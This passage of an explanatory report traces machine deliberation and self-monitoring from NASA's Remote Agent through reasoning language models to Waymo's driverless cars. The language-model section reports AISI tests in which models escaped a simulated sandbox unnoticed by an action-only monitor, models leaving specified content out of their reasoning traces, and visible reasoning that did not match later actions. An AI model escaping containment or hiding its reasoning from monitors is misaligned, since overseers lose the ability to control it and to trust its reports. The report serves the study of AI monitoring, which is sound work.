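$$p(\tau \mid O) \propto p(O \mid \tau)\, p(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a possible change in the hardware and $O$ is the set of readings. The probability $p(O \mid \tau)$ is 0 if the change would contradict the readings and 1 if the change would guarantee them. Williams and Nayak acknowledge that values in between are hard to estimate.

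Suppose that a switch fails to respond to a command one time in 100, and that a position sensor and a current sensor each wrongly read "on" or "off" one time in 100. If both sensors report that the switch is still on after a command to turn it off, the two main explanations are that the switch failed and both sensors are right ($0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 0.0098$), or that the switch worked and both sensors are wrong ($0.99 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0001$). A switch failure is therefore about 99 times more likely. If only the position sensor reported "on", the odds would be reversed and Livingstone should diagnose a fault in that sensor.

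Livingstone could find the best combination without checking billions of them. Once it found that "the switch is off and both sensors are working" contradicted the readings, it could reject every combination containing those three modes, whatever the thrusters were doing. In Williams and Nayak's tests on a simulated spacecraft with 80 components, modelled on the Saturn probe Cassini, Livingstone checked between 4 and 16 candidates per fault and took less than six seconds.

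### Reasoning about itself without sentences

Remote Agent planned in several places. The planner searched through possible schedules, and Livingstone compared possible repairs. Williams and Nayak call Livingstone "reactive" in the sense that it responded quickly and looked only one step ahead. But it still worked out what an action would do before recommending it, rather than mapping a situation straight to an action.

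Some of this was also self-directed deliberation, since Livingstone reasoned about the condition of the spacecraft it was helping to control. In *Immobile Robots AI in the New Millennium* (1996), Williams and Nayak describe a class of such machines, including power grids and chemical plants, that would use their sensors to "model themselves" and then reconfigure themselves to survive for decades.

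Livingstone's model consists of logical formulas, which could be considered sentences. One states in effect that if a valve driver is on and receives the command "open", it passes "open" to the valve. But engineers wrote these formulas before the flight. During the flight, Livingstone assigned values to variables and checked whether they were consistent, and the executive received a result such as "switch: stuck on". If such a result counts as a sentence, so does the distance estimate that a car's filter carries from one moment to the next, and Faudemay's definition of deliberation would then cover nearly every computer.

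During the experiment, software on the ground described events on the spacecraft in plain English sentences and emailed these to 2,000 subscribers. Remote Agent never received the messages, so they had no effect on what it did next.

A spacecraft can also operate without any of this reasoning on board. Traditionally, when something breaks outside a critical manoeuvre, the spacecraft puts itself into a safe state and waits while people on Earth work out what to do. Pandu Nayak, one of Remote Agent's developers, said that without onboard planning the ground team would have needed days to make a new plan for finishing the tests.

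### What happened in flight

The team planned a 12-hour trial, in which Remote Agent would follow a plan made on the ground, and then a six-day test with onboard planning. In March 1999, the mission's managers limited the engine to 12 hours of thrust, so the team replaced the six-day test with a two-day one. An unrelated fault on the spacecraft in early May then took up a week of the available time, and everyone agreed to skip the 12-hour trial.

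Remote Agent took over shortly after 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. The team soon noticed that the planner was backing up and retrying much more than it had in the same test on the ground the day before. They later discovered that the spacecraft's file of asteroid targets differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. It still found a plan, and Remote Agent then dealt with the stuck camera, photographed asteroids and started the engine.

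At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the software failed to turn the engine off. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), which carries a statement from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reports that the component that issues commands had suspended operation while other parts of the software kept running. The spacecraft was in no danger. Ground staff sent low-level commands to collect information about the problem, then stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives met.

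By late Tuesday afternoon the team had found the bug. They put together a new six-hour test in about ten hours, and Remote Agent ran it on Friday. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes the three simulated faults in this test. Remote Agent reset an electronics unit that had stopped responding, and in another case correctly attributed the fault to a sensor instead of the device it was measuring. In the third, a thruster valve stuck closed. Livingstone could only narrow the failure to one of a pair of valves, but switching to a different set of thrusters would work whichever one had failed.

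The Friday test completed the remaining objectives. This was a good result for a first flight, but the objectives were mostly to demonstrate each ability, not to measure its reliability. The team also chose the faults and had rehearsed them on the ground. Testing before the flight showed that the planner would fail to find a plan in time from about 0.5% of possible starting times, and the team designed the two-day test to avoid known problems of this kind. An earlier version completed a simulated arrival at Saturn despite unplanned bugs in the simulator, which is some evidence that the approach could handle surprises.

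### Two threads waiting for each other

The bug was in the executive, which ran several threads, or sequences of instructions, at the same time. Two of them took turns, each waiting for a message from the other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how this could go wrong. One thread kept count of the messages it had dealt with. If the total number sent was still the same, it went to sleep until another message arrived. With made-up numbers, the failure goes like this:

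1. Thread A has dealt with five messages. It checks the total, which is also five, and decides to sleep.
2. Just before A falls asleep, thread B sends a sixth message.
3. A falls asleep anyway, because it has already done its check. The sixth message came too early to wake it.
4. B waits for A's reply before sending anything else, so both threads wait forever.

This is called a deadlock. The executive needed a "critical section", which would have prevented any other thread from running after A's check and before A went to sleep. The sixth message would then have arrived either before the check, keeping A awake, or after A was asleep, waking it.

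The team had run the program about 3,000 times on the ground without seeing this deadlock. If conditions in flight had been the same, the team could have been 95% confident that the chance of a deadlock was at most about 1 in 1,000 per run. But the order in which threads run is very sensitive to what else the computer is doing, so the risk on the spacecraft may have been much higher.

Havelund and colleagues had found the same kind of error two years earlier, in a different part of the executive. They used a model checker, which tries every order in which the threads in a simplified version of the code can run. After that check had finished, the team wrote the part that failed in flight. When the researchers heard about the failure, they got the code and found the deadlock over a weekend without being told where it was, and some recognised the pattern from 1997.

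### The parts that Livingstone didn't model

Livingstone's model covered switches, valves, thrusters, sensors, the engine and the data bus, but not the executive. Most components in the model had an "unknown" mode for behaviour that fitted none of the expected modes, so Livingstone could detect a failure nobody had foreseen. But it could assign that mode only to components in the model, so it could not attribute a failure to the executive.

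The readings from the engine wouldn't have helped much either. Livingstone compared the hardware's behaviour with the executive's commands. The executive had commanded the engine to start thrusting but never to stop, so an engine that was still thrusting was behaving as commanded. Even if Livingstone had detected the problem, it could only recommend a repair to the executive, and the part of the executive that carried out plans was stuck.

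Remote Agent could diagnose faults in the spacecraft's hardware, but people on Earth noticed this failure, requested more information and found the cause in the program's own code. The program's records and messages were useful, though JPL's press release goes further and says that Remote Agent "provided all the clues" for resolving the failure.

A system can diagnose only the parts of itself that it models, but even a simple model can be useful. Remote Agent's plan specified when thrusting should end. A separate timer that didn't model threads or messages could still have raised an alarm when no shutdown command followed. The timer could also fail, and so could a second timer that checked the first. More monitors make an undetected failure less likely, but designers eventually have to rely on people or on a part that nothing else in the system checks.

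A model of a part isn't enough if the information about that part is wrong. During Friday's test, a message about the engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent, which made Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state wrong, though this did no harm. Bernard and colleagues never found out why the message was lost, but they note that resending the readings at regular intervals would have prevented the problem.

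### Onboard autonomy since 1999

NASA continued this work on Earth Observing One, a satellite whose onboard software searched its images for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods, and planned follow-up observations without waiting for instructions. Engineers also uploaded a second version of Livingstone, which monitored the satellite while the onboard planner controlled it.

On Mars, the Perseverance rover makes many driving decisions itself. Vandi Verma and colleagues reported in 2023 that its navigation software had evaluated the terrain for 88% of the 17.7 km the rover drove in its first Martian year. The rover can also choose rocks to study with one of its instruments. NASA planned to start using an onboard scheduler in October 2023 that would rearrange the rover's activities when some took more or less time than expected. In July 2025, JPL tested a small satellite, CogniSAT-6,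 that looked ahead along its orbit, checked for clouds and decided where to point its camera, all within about 90 seconds.

Some recent AI planning happens on Earth instead. In December 2025, JPL used Anthropic's language model Claude to choose waypoints for two of Perseverance's drives from images and terrain data. Engineers checked the route in a simulation before sending it to the rover, which drove about 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second. Claude never ran on the rover, so these drives show that it can help plan a route but don't show that it can control a spacecraft.

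In 2026, most onboard decisions are still fairly narrow, such as how to get around a rock or what to photograph, and people choose the larger goals. After a serious fault, spacecraft still usually enter a safe state and wait for engineers on Earth to find out what went wrong.

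## Faudemay's two-network design and the language models that resemble it

Unlike Remote Agent, which reasoned about its hardware without producing sentences, the machine Faudemay wanted would reason in sentences. His 2016 paper sketched a design, which he hadn't built, with two neural networks, the second checking what the first has written. Language models that write out their reasoning now do much of what he hoped for, though their developers took a different approach and usually used only one network.

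### One network writes and another checks

The first network, A, receives text one character at a time. The characters go into a row of $n$ cells, and each new character pushes the others along. Above the cells are $j_{max}$ layers of artificial neurons. The top layer produces a choice among the system's possible actions and a short string of characters. Both return to the entry layer, next to the sentence already in the cells. In simplified notation, this loop is Faudemay's equation (4):

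$$x_0(t+1) = \big(\text{INPUT}(t+1),\; x_{j_{max}}(t)\big) \qquad (4)$$

Here $x_0$ is what the entry layer receives and $x_{j_{max}}$ is what the top layer produced one step earlier. Suppose a network's only neuron outputs half the sum of its new input and its previous output. If the inputs are 1, 0 and 0, its outputs are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Without the loop they would be 0.5, 0 and 0. The loop makes the network depend on its own past, which is what makes a system reflexive.

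The second network, B, has the same knowledge of the world as A. It reads A's sentences and actions and decides whether to release them. Suppose both networks have learned that the museum closes on Mondays, and that today is Monday. While working out a route, A writes "let's go to the museum". B only has to check the finished sentence, so it may detect the conflict and hold the sentence back. The system has still deliberated by Faudemay's definition, because the sentence fed into its later processing, even though nobody outside saw it.

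Checking takes time, and equation (5) gives the delay in steps:

$$m = n + j'_{max} \qquad (5)$$

B presumably needs $n$ steps to take in $n$ characters and one more for each of its own $j'_{max}$ layers. With 60 characters and 5 layers, the delay is 65 steps. If each step took 10 milliseconds, that would be 0.65 seconds, which hardly matters in a conversation, but a car travelling at 72 km/h would cover 13 m in that time.

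Sharing A's knowledge also limits which errors B can catch. Suppose 10 of every 100 sentences that A writes are wrong. If B missed one error in ten, whatever the cause, only one wrong sentence would get past it. But if all ten errors came from false information that both networks share, B would probably miss them all. B is mainly useful for catching slips, where A has the right information but fails to use it.

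B needs no information about A, either, and can process A's sentence like any other text. In this respect the design is as "flat" as the generative adversarial network that Lewis and Sarkadi describe. They see a very reduced form of reflection in some belief-desire-intention agents, which follow system-wide instructions to select a deliberation strategy.

### Needs, goals and a model of self

Faudemay also lists a model of self as a property of the full system. With this model, B could check the sentence "I can carry this box" against a record of what the robot can lift. He also wanted the system to model the people it talks to. It was supposed to learn the concepts and values associated with several authors and take these into account when judging questions and answers.

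His goal system draws on MicroPsi, a computer model of motivation by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach. A MicroPsi agent has built-in needs, such as the need for energy, for company or to reduce its uncertainty. The further a need is from its target level, the stronger the agent's urge to satisfy it. The agent learns which situations satisfy which needs, and these situations become its goals.

Suppose a robot's energy is at 30 with a target of 80, and its certainty about its surroundings is at 60 with a target of 70. The gaps are 50 and 10, so it looks for a charger before it explores. Once it has charged to 78, the gaps are 2 and 10, and it goes exploring. (The real model also factors in how urgent a need is and how likely the agent is to succeed.) The robot changes its goal without being told to, so it has more of what Castelfranchi calls motivational autonomy than a driverless taxi does.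 But its designer chose the needs and their targets, and this design gives the robot no way to evaluate them.

### Three conjectures and an index

Faudemay presents his main claims as conjectures. The first is that a neural network can't implement a reflexive system unless it has certain structural properties, including recurrence, the kind of loop in equation (4). The second is that a system with all the properties he describes would be a complete reflexive autonomous system (r-complete). A variant of the second conjecture covers d-complete systems, which also deliberate. The third is that neural networks, symbolic programs or a mixture of the two could have these properties.

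The second conjecture is of limited help in separating action from deliberation, because its list of properties includes the two-network arrangement, which Faudemay introduced to make deliberation possible. He says the list is sufficient but not necessary, so an r-complete system without a second network remains possible. But the conjecture doesn't specify what such a system would need, which someone building a car without deliberation would want to know.

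He also proposed a reflexivity index but left its exact composition to later papers. One version would score each property between 0 and 1 and multiply the scores. Counting each of the paper's relevant sections as one property gives 16 properties. A system that scored 0.9 on all 16 would get $0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$, which seems too low for a nearly complete system. A system with 15 perfect scores and one zero would get 0, the same as a system with none of the properties.

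By this measure, a reflexive car that never produces a sentence would score 0 for deliberation and therefore 0 overall, although Faudemay's categories allow for complete systems that don't deliberate. His alternative, adding the logarithms of the scores and a constant, has the same problem because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Giving some properties more weight, as he suggests, wouldn't help. An average would avoid the problem, since 15 perfect scores and one zero would average about 0.94, but it would also let a system make up for having no memory by being good at recognising pictures.

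Faudemay reported no experiment, but he planned to write the system in Python over the following months, with 30,000 to a million neurons, roughly the range from a fruit fly to a honeybee. It would learn from Wikipedia and other online text and then answer questions. He expected to check the index against people's subjective judgements, for example in a Turing test, which would have given the conjectures some independent support. He seems never to have published results from the planned experiment.

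### Language models that write before they answer

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It chooses each token by running the text so far through its layers, then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* uses the term "modern reasoning model" for models such as GPT-5 Thinking, which write a reasoning trace in this way before they give an answer.

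Such a model meets Faudemay's definition of deliberation almost word for word, because it produces sentences that feed into its own later processing. It also has a version of the loop in equation (4). While a standard language model is choosing a token, information only moves up through the layers. The chosen token then becomes part of the text, which enters at the bottom layer when the model chooses the next token.

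The loop does useful work. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), current reasoning models use their traces extensively for serial computation, meaning steps that have to happen one after another. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer can do one step. The task is to follow a chain of 300 references, where each entry in a list gives the position of the next. The model can't reach the end in one run through its layers, because each step needs the result of the last. If it writes down where it has got to after every 100 steps, three runs are enough. (Real networks don't divide up their work so neatly.)

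The clearest difference from Faudemay's design is that the model needs no second network. The same network can write "let's go to the museum", read this back as part of its input, and continue with "but it's Monday, so the museum is closed". It has no separate gate to hold a sentence back, but because the trace comes before the answer, the model can still drop a bad idea before anyone acts on it.

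The model also differs in where its goals come from. Training adjusts its weights to make some kinds of output more likely, and the instructions in its input then give it a particular task. It has no needs that run low between conversations. Someone who asks for a French translation and then changes "French" to "Spanish" will get Spanish, so the task passes the rough test of a represented goal, a target that somebody can change. Tendencies that come from training, such as helpfulness, are harder to classify. As with the network trained to avoid collisions, such a tendency could be a represented goal or only a habit.

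A chatbot isn't d-complete, because Faudemay reserved that term for embodied systems that can move around. It may come closer to his other ideal, a "fully reflexive" system, which must process text, images, video and sound. So a system can deliberate in his sense without a body or the needs he thought its goals would come from.

### A second model as a monitor

Something like network B has reappeared for a different purpose, to stop AI agents from taking harmful actions. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, describes the now typical practice of having one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and its reasoning text. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) explains that the monitor can read the actions, the reasoning text,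 or both.

Like B, the monitor reads another network's output and helps decide whether it goes any further. But B is part of the system that is deliberating, while a monitor is there for the people overseeing the agent. If the monitor silently blocks an action, the agent hasn't deliberated about it. If the agent receives the monitor's objection in words and uses it to choose something else, the pair looks much more like Faudemay's design.

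A monitor that reads only a model's actions can miss an escape. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes AISI tests in which models tried to get out of a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, under such a monitor. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

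### Noticing an injected thought

Reasoning traces often contain remarks about the model itself, such as "I made a mistake in the second step". Such a remark is self-directed deliberation if it affects what the model does next. But the model could have found its mistake by rereading its own text, as B could have, so it remains unclear whether the model can also detect what is happening inside its network. Asking the model won't settle this, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts, and it can imitate them.

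Anthropic tried to get around this in experiments that it first reported in 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes a method called concept injection, in which the experimenter changes a model's internal activity and checks whether the model reports the change. For a word such as "dust", it works roughly like this:

1. The experimenter asks the model to talk about dust and records its internal activity just before it replies.
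2. Subtracting the average activity for other words leaves a pattern that stands for dust in particular.
3. In a new conversation, the experimenter tells the model that half the trials will include an injected "thought", and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. While the model processes the question and replies, the experimenter adds the dust pattern to its activity at one layer.
5. A second model grades the reply. To count as a success, the reply has to be coherent, report an injected thought, name it correctly, and report it *before* mentioning the word.

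The last condition matters because a strong enough pattern will make the model write about dust anyway, and the model might then infer the injection from its own output. In one failed trial, the model first reported detecting nothing, then wrote "amphitheaters" in a sentence where the word made no sense, and only then reported an injection.

Of the nine generally released Claude models that Lindsey tested, Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the two best performers. It succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and injection strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Injecting the same patterns didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so the patterns weren't simply making it more agreeable.

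A "yes" from this model is therefore good evidence of an injection, but a "no" is very weak evidence that there wasn't one. If we count every failed trial as a "no", then in 100 trials with 50 injections the model would say "no" 40 times when there was an injection and 50 times when there wasn't. After a "no", the chance of an injection falls only from 50% to 44%. The model's ability to detect injections also depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 injections led to a reply that suggested the model had noticed the concept.

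Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to deliberation about one's own commitments. He wrote the model's reply for it, using an out-of-place word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity from before the reply, it tended to accept the word as its own. This suggests it was checking an internal record of what it had been about to say, not just judging whether "bread" fitted the conversation.

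Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not pass through the model's own earlier output. The model must also have an internal representation *of* the state, such as "a thought about dust", and not just a tendency to output the word "dust". He acknowledges that the experiments support this last condition only indirectly. Network B would fail the third condition, because it gets information about A only from A's output.

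### Knowing that something is odd

Several groups repeated the experiment on open-weight models in 2026. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen detected an injection in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 32%. Neither reported an injection in the control trials, although there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Both named the injected concept much less often, at most 14% of the time at any layer.

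When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partly recognised the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, but they generally weren't. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. They compare this with an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people also invent explanations for what is going on in their own minds.

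A large share of Qwen's "yes" answers about detecting injected thoughts could come from a tendency to agree with strange suggestions. At many layers, injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so Lederman and Mahowald think there is a real effect at those settings.

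In small models, this tendency may account for all of them. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared how much an injection shifted the model towards "yes" on the introspection question and on questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. If the model were introspecting, only its answer to the introspection question should shift much. Stronger injections increased the general bias towards "yes" without making the model more sensitive to its own state. Lindsey had run a similar check on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no such bias, so the result doesn't carry over to every model.

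Stopping the injection before the model answers can reduce the problem. *Latent Introspection* (2026) did this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so that the injected pattern could affect the answer only through traces left in the earlier processing. The paper reports that models can detect an injection that has already ended. Lederman and Mahowald also found signs that models detect more than their answers show. In trials where Qwen or Llama answered that it had noticed nothing, the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed the "yes".

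The most serious objection is that the model may be detecting only that something is odd, not that someone has altered its activity. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that both are true in exactly the same trials of Lindsey's design. They added trials in which they left the model's activity alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when given a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, the models couldn't reliably distinguish this from injected thoughts.

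Singh and colleagues also argue that even perfect detection wouldn't be enough to show introspection. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever total activity went above a threshold, without representing any particular state of the network. They compare real introspection to a program that can get descriptions of the values in its own memory and act on those descriptions, not just use the values. They tested different models than Lindsey did, and their tests don't cover Lindsey's experiment with "bread". They don't claim that no language model introspects, and they think researchers could probably train a model to separate the two kinds of interference.

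As of late 2026, the evidence supports only a modest claim: some language models have an unreliable sense that their processing is unusual. Livingstone could do more on Deep Space 1. It could identify the switch most likely to be faulty because engineers had given it a model of the hardware, while the language models usually can't identify what was injected. But self-directed deliberation doesn't require this kind of access. A model that writes a plan, rereads it ten steps later and considers whether to drop it is deliberating about its own commitment, because the commitment is in the text. Language models can already do this quite well, but they are much less reliable about states they haven't written down.

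### Solving problems without writing

Models can also solve a growing range of problems without visible reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Researchers test this by making a model answer immediately. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 43 sets of tasks and estimates how long people typically take to do tasks that a model gets right half the time. This was about three minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the figure for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

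It then rose much faster. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the time horizon of OpenAI's newer model at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the model did so well that the tests could barely measure it. At one doubling a year, reaching even 15 minutes should have taken more than two years. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted about 7 minutes by 2028. AISI found something similar in mathematics. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models AISI had tested could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes.

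OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The paper measures prediction by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better. A model split evenly between four possible next tokens has a perplexity of 4, which falls to 2 if it narrows them to two equally likely ones. Models with lower perplexity reasoned better without a trace, and some changes in architecture helped too. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post by draganover (2026) on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence for the link. If the link holds, developers will keep increasing this ability even if they never aim to, because the first stage of training is meant to improve prediction.

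GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing a token. The activity at the top of the loop returns to the bottom, as in equation (4), without having to become text. Such a model could follow the chain of 300 references in three passes through the loop, without writing anything down. It would be reflexive while it did so, but it wouldn't be deliberating by Faudemay's definition.

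A definition based on sentences therefore seems a rather arbitrary description of thinking. Suppose one model solves a problem in a page of written steps and another goes through equivalent steps inside its loop. Faudemay's definition counts only the first as deliberation. If it included all internal steps, it would cover nearly every computer, so it seems better to ask separately whether a system plans.

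The time estimates measure how hard a problem is for people, so they don't settle whether GPT-6 Astra plans internally. A pocket calculator can instantly do a long division that would take most people several minutes, and it does so without comparing possible futures. GPT-6 Astra improved clearly on tasks that need many steps in sequence, such as following chains of references and solving puzzles, so it is probably doing more than recalling answers. But showing that it weighs alternatives would take work like that on the Sokoban networks, where researchers found planned routes in the network's activity and changed them.

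Sentences still have the large advantage that people can read them. Faudemay thought neural networks would be easier to build than symbolic systems, but that users might be able to understand a symbolic system. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, describes written reasoning as a rare opportunity to check AI systems for an intent to misbehave, and warns that this opportunity may be fragile. OpenAI reports that reading a model's reasoning trace can be far more effective than looking only at its actions and answers.

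A readable trace is useful only if it contains the information that matters. *Monitorability Is Trainable* documents cases in which advanced models' visible reasoning didn't match their subsequent answers or actions. It also reports that training models to keep as much information as possible about the coming output in the trace made their behaviour easier to predict from it. Other kinds of training can have the opposite effect. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models can both make a model better at controlling what its trace contains. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, although they still struggled to do so over traces of tens of thousands of words.

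## Waymo's driverless cars

A language model can often take a minute to write out its reasoning, but a car at 30 mph travels more than 13 m every second. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen US metropolitan areas. Its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, which makes them the best available test of Faudemay's remark that an autonomous car may not need deliberation. The remark is still hard to test, mainly because Waymo has published the general design of its software but few of the details.

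### From sensors to steering

Suppose a Waymo car comes up behind a van that has stopped in its lane, and would have to use the oncoming lane to get past. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the main components of the software. A decision about the van would go through them roughly like this:

1. A network called the sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It produces a list of objects, including the van and an oncoming car.
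2. Another network, the world decoder, predicts what the other road users will do and generates trajectories that the car could follow.
3. A separate validation layer checks the proposed trajectories.
4. The car starts to follow a trajectory that has passed, and the process repeats with new sensor data.

The encoder combines its data over time, so the car is reflexive, like the filter that tracks a distance. The encoder also passes on more than a list of objects. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that programmers of early driverless cars chose what to record about each object, such as a vehicle's speed and whether its turn signal was on. Waymo's network learns what to record, which might include the position of a pedestrian's head and arms.

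The validation layer checks trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's August 2026 post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. If passing the van would take four seconds at 8 m/s and the oncoming car is travelling at 15 m/s, the two cars would close 92 m in that time. If they start 120 m apart, they would still be 28 m apart when the Waymo car returns to its lane. If they start 80 m apart, they would collide, so the layer should block the trajectory.

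The layer's role resembles that of Faudemay's second network. The arrangement is also planning, at least in a minimal sense, because the car can reject an action based on its predicted result. Waymo's posts don't explain how the car chooses when several trajectories pass, or what it does when none do.

### Hints from a slower model

The world decoder also gets input from a vision-language model (VLM), a network that processes images and text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini, then trained it further on driving data. The VLM interprets rare scenes that require general knowledge. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear. The sensor fusion encoder might find nothing in the way, but the VLM can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

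In its August 2026 post, Waymo calls these signals "hints" and says that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and lack the spatial awareness to drive by themselves. A model that works token by token can take a long and unpredictable time to respond. If it needs two seconds and a child steps out 15 m ahead of a car doing 30 mph, the hint will come too late, because the car will reach that point in 1.1 seconds. At the same speed, a car that can see the burning vehicle from 200 m away has about 15 seconds before reaching it, so a two-second delay hardly matters.

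Waymo calls the VLM's work "deep, deliberative reasoning", but it isn't clear that this is verbal deliberation in Faudemay's sense. The hint might be a sentence, such as "vehicle on fire", or a list of numbers. Waymo refers to the VLM as an encoder, which suggests numbers. The VLM could still generate intermediate sentences before producing those numbers, but Waymo hasn't said whether it does.

### In the car, in training and at a desk

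Waymo first trains large "teacher" models, which are among the most capable parts of its system but are too big to run in a car. It then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do. The student models run on board and are arranged like the larger system, so the car presumably runs a smaller version of the VLM.

Two other systems work away from the road. The Simulator creates traffic that responds to the car's actions. If the car brakes for a vehicle cutting across three lanes, the simulated drivers behind it react, unlike those in a replayed recording. The Critic reviews both real and simulated driving and flags poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives to use as training data. The driving software also learns in simulation from rewards and penalties. Waymo has therefore moved much of the evaluation to before and after the trip, much as the searchless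 chess network learned from a program that searched.

People also help the cars remotely, which Waymo calls fleet response. In a 2024 blog post, Waymo explained that a car can contact a person about an unusual situation, for example to check whether a lane is closed. The person can answer or suggest a path but doesn't steer, and the car's software decides whether to follow the suggestion. In these cases, a person may do some of the deliberation behind the car's next move.

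### Goals that can conflict

A car needs several goals at once. In *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Rakow (2023) describes a mission as a prioritised list of goals, such as reaching a destination within a given time, obeying the speed limit, keeping a safe distance and, above all, avoiding severe collisions.

The destination is the easiest of these goals to locate in a Waymo car because it is a stored target, and if the passenger changes it, the route changes too. The goals of driving safely and obeying traffic law are partly in the validation layer, which checks trajectories against limits that engineers could presumably change. They are also partly in the driving network, where it is harder to tell a represented goal from a habit.

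The best public evidence about the priorities comes from a failure. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. The failure went like this:

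1. The car stopped, or was stopping, for the bus.
2. New prediction software, which Waymo had rolled out widely that September, led the car to conclude that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The car also had a goal of not blocking such vehicles. In the form's words, it "reasoned that it should proceed".
4. It drove past the bus.

The goal in step 3 existed before the update, but it came into conflict with staying stopped only when the predictions changed. Waymo fixed this by preventing that goal from overriding the goal of staying stopped, so the car has something like Faudemay's goal system, with priorities that affect what it does. The form doesn't show whether engineers edited an explicit priority or retrained a network until its behaviour changed.

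### Faults, limits and safe stops

According to the company's 2021 safety report, Waymo's cars also check themselves for faults thousands of times a second and have backup systems for braking, steering and computing. If a fault, a collision or a change in the weather makes it unsafe for a car to continue, it has to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over or stopping. The right response depends on the road, the traffic and how serious the fault is. For example, if a car is in the middle lane of a freeway when a sensor starts to fail, driving to the shoulder may be safer than stopping in the lane.

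Rakow points out that a car without information on whether the road ahead is slippery must still keep driving for the moment, because it can't stop instantly and often shouldn't. A spacecraft can usually wait in its safe state, but a car must complete at least one more manoeuvre.

The car must also stay within the conditions that Waymo has approved for it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. A car can obey such limits without any understanding of why it might be unfit to drive there. Waymo's staff identified the problem here, whereas English law expects drowsy drivers to notice their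 own condition.

### A module that looks after the car

The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis thinks full autonomy requires more than this. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) divides what an agent must deal with into the World, meaning everything outside it, and the Self, meaning its own hardware, software and knowledge. In his design, one module perceives the World and another responds to it. He calls the second module "reactive", but it predicts possible futures and compares plans, so it is a planner in this report's terms. A third, "proactive" module monitors the Self. When the agent loses something it needs to operate, this module lists goals that would restore it, chooses one and passes it on.

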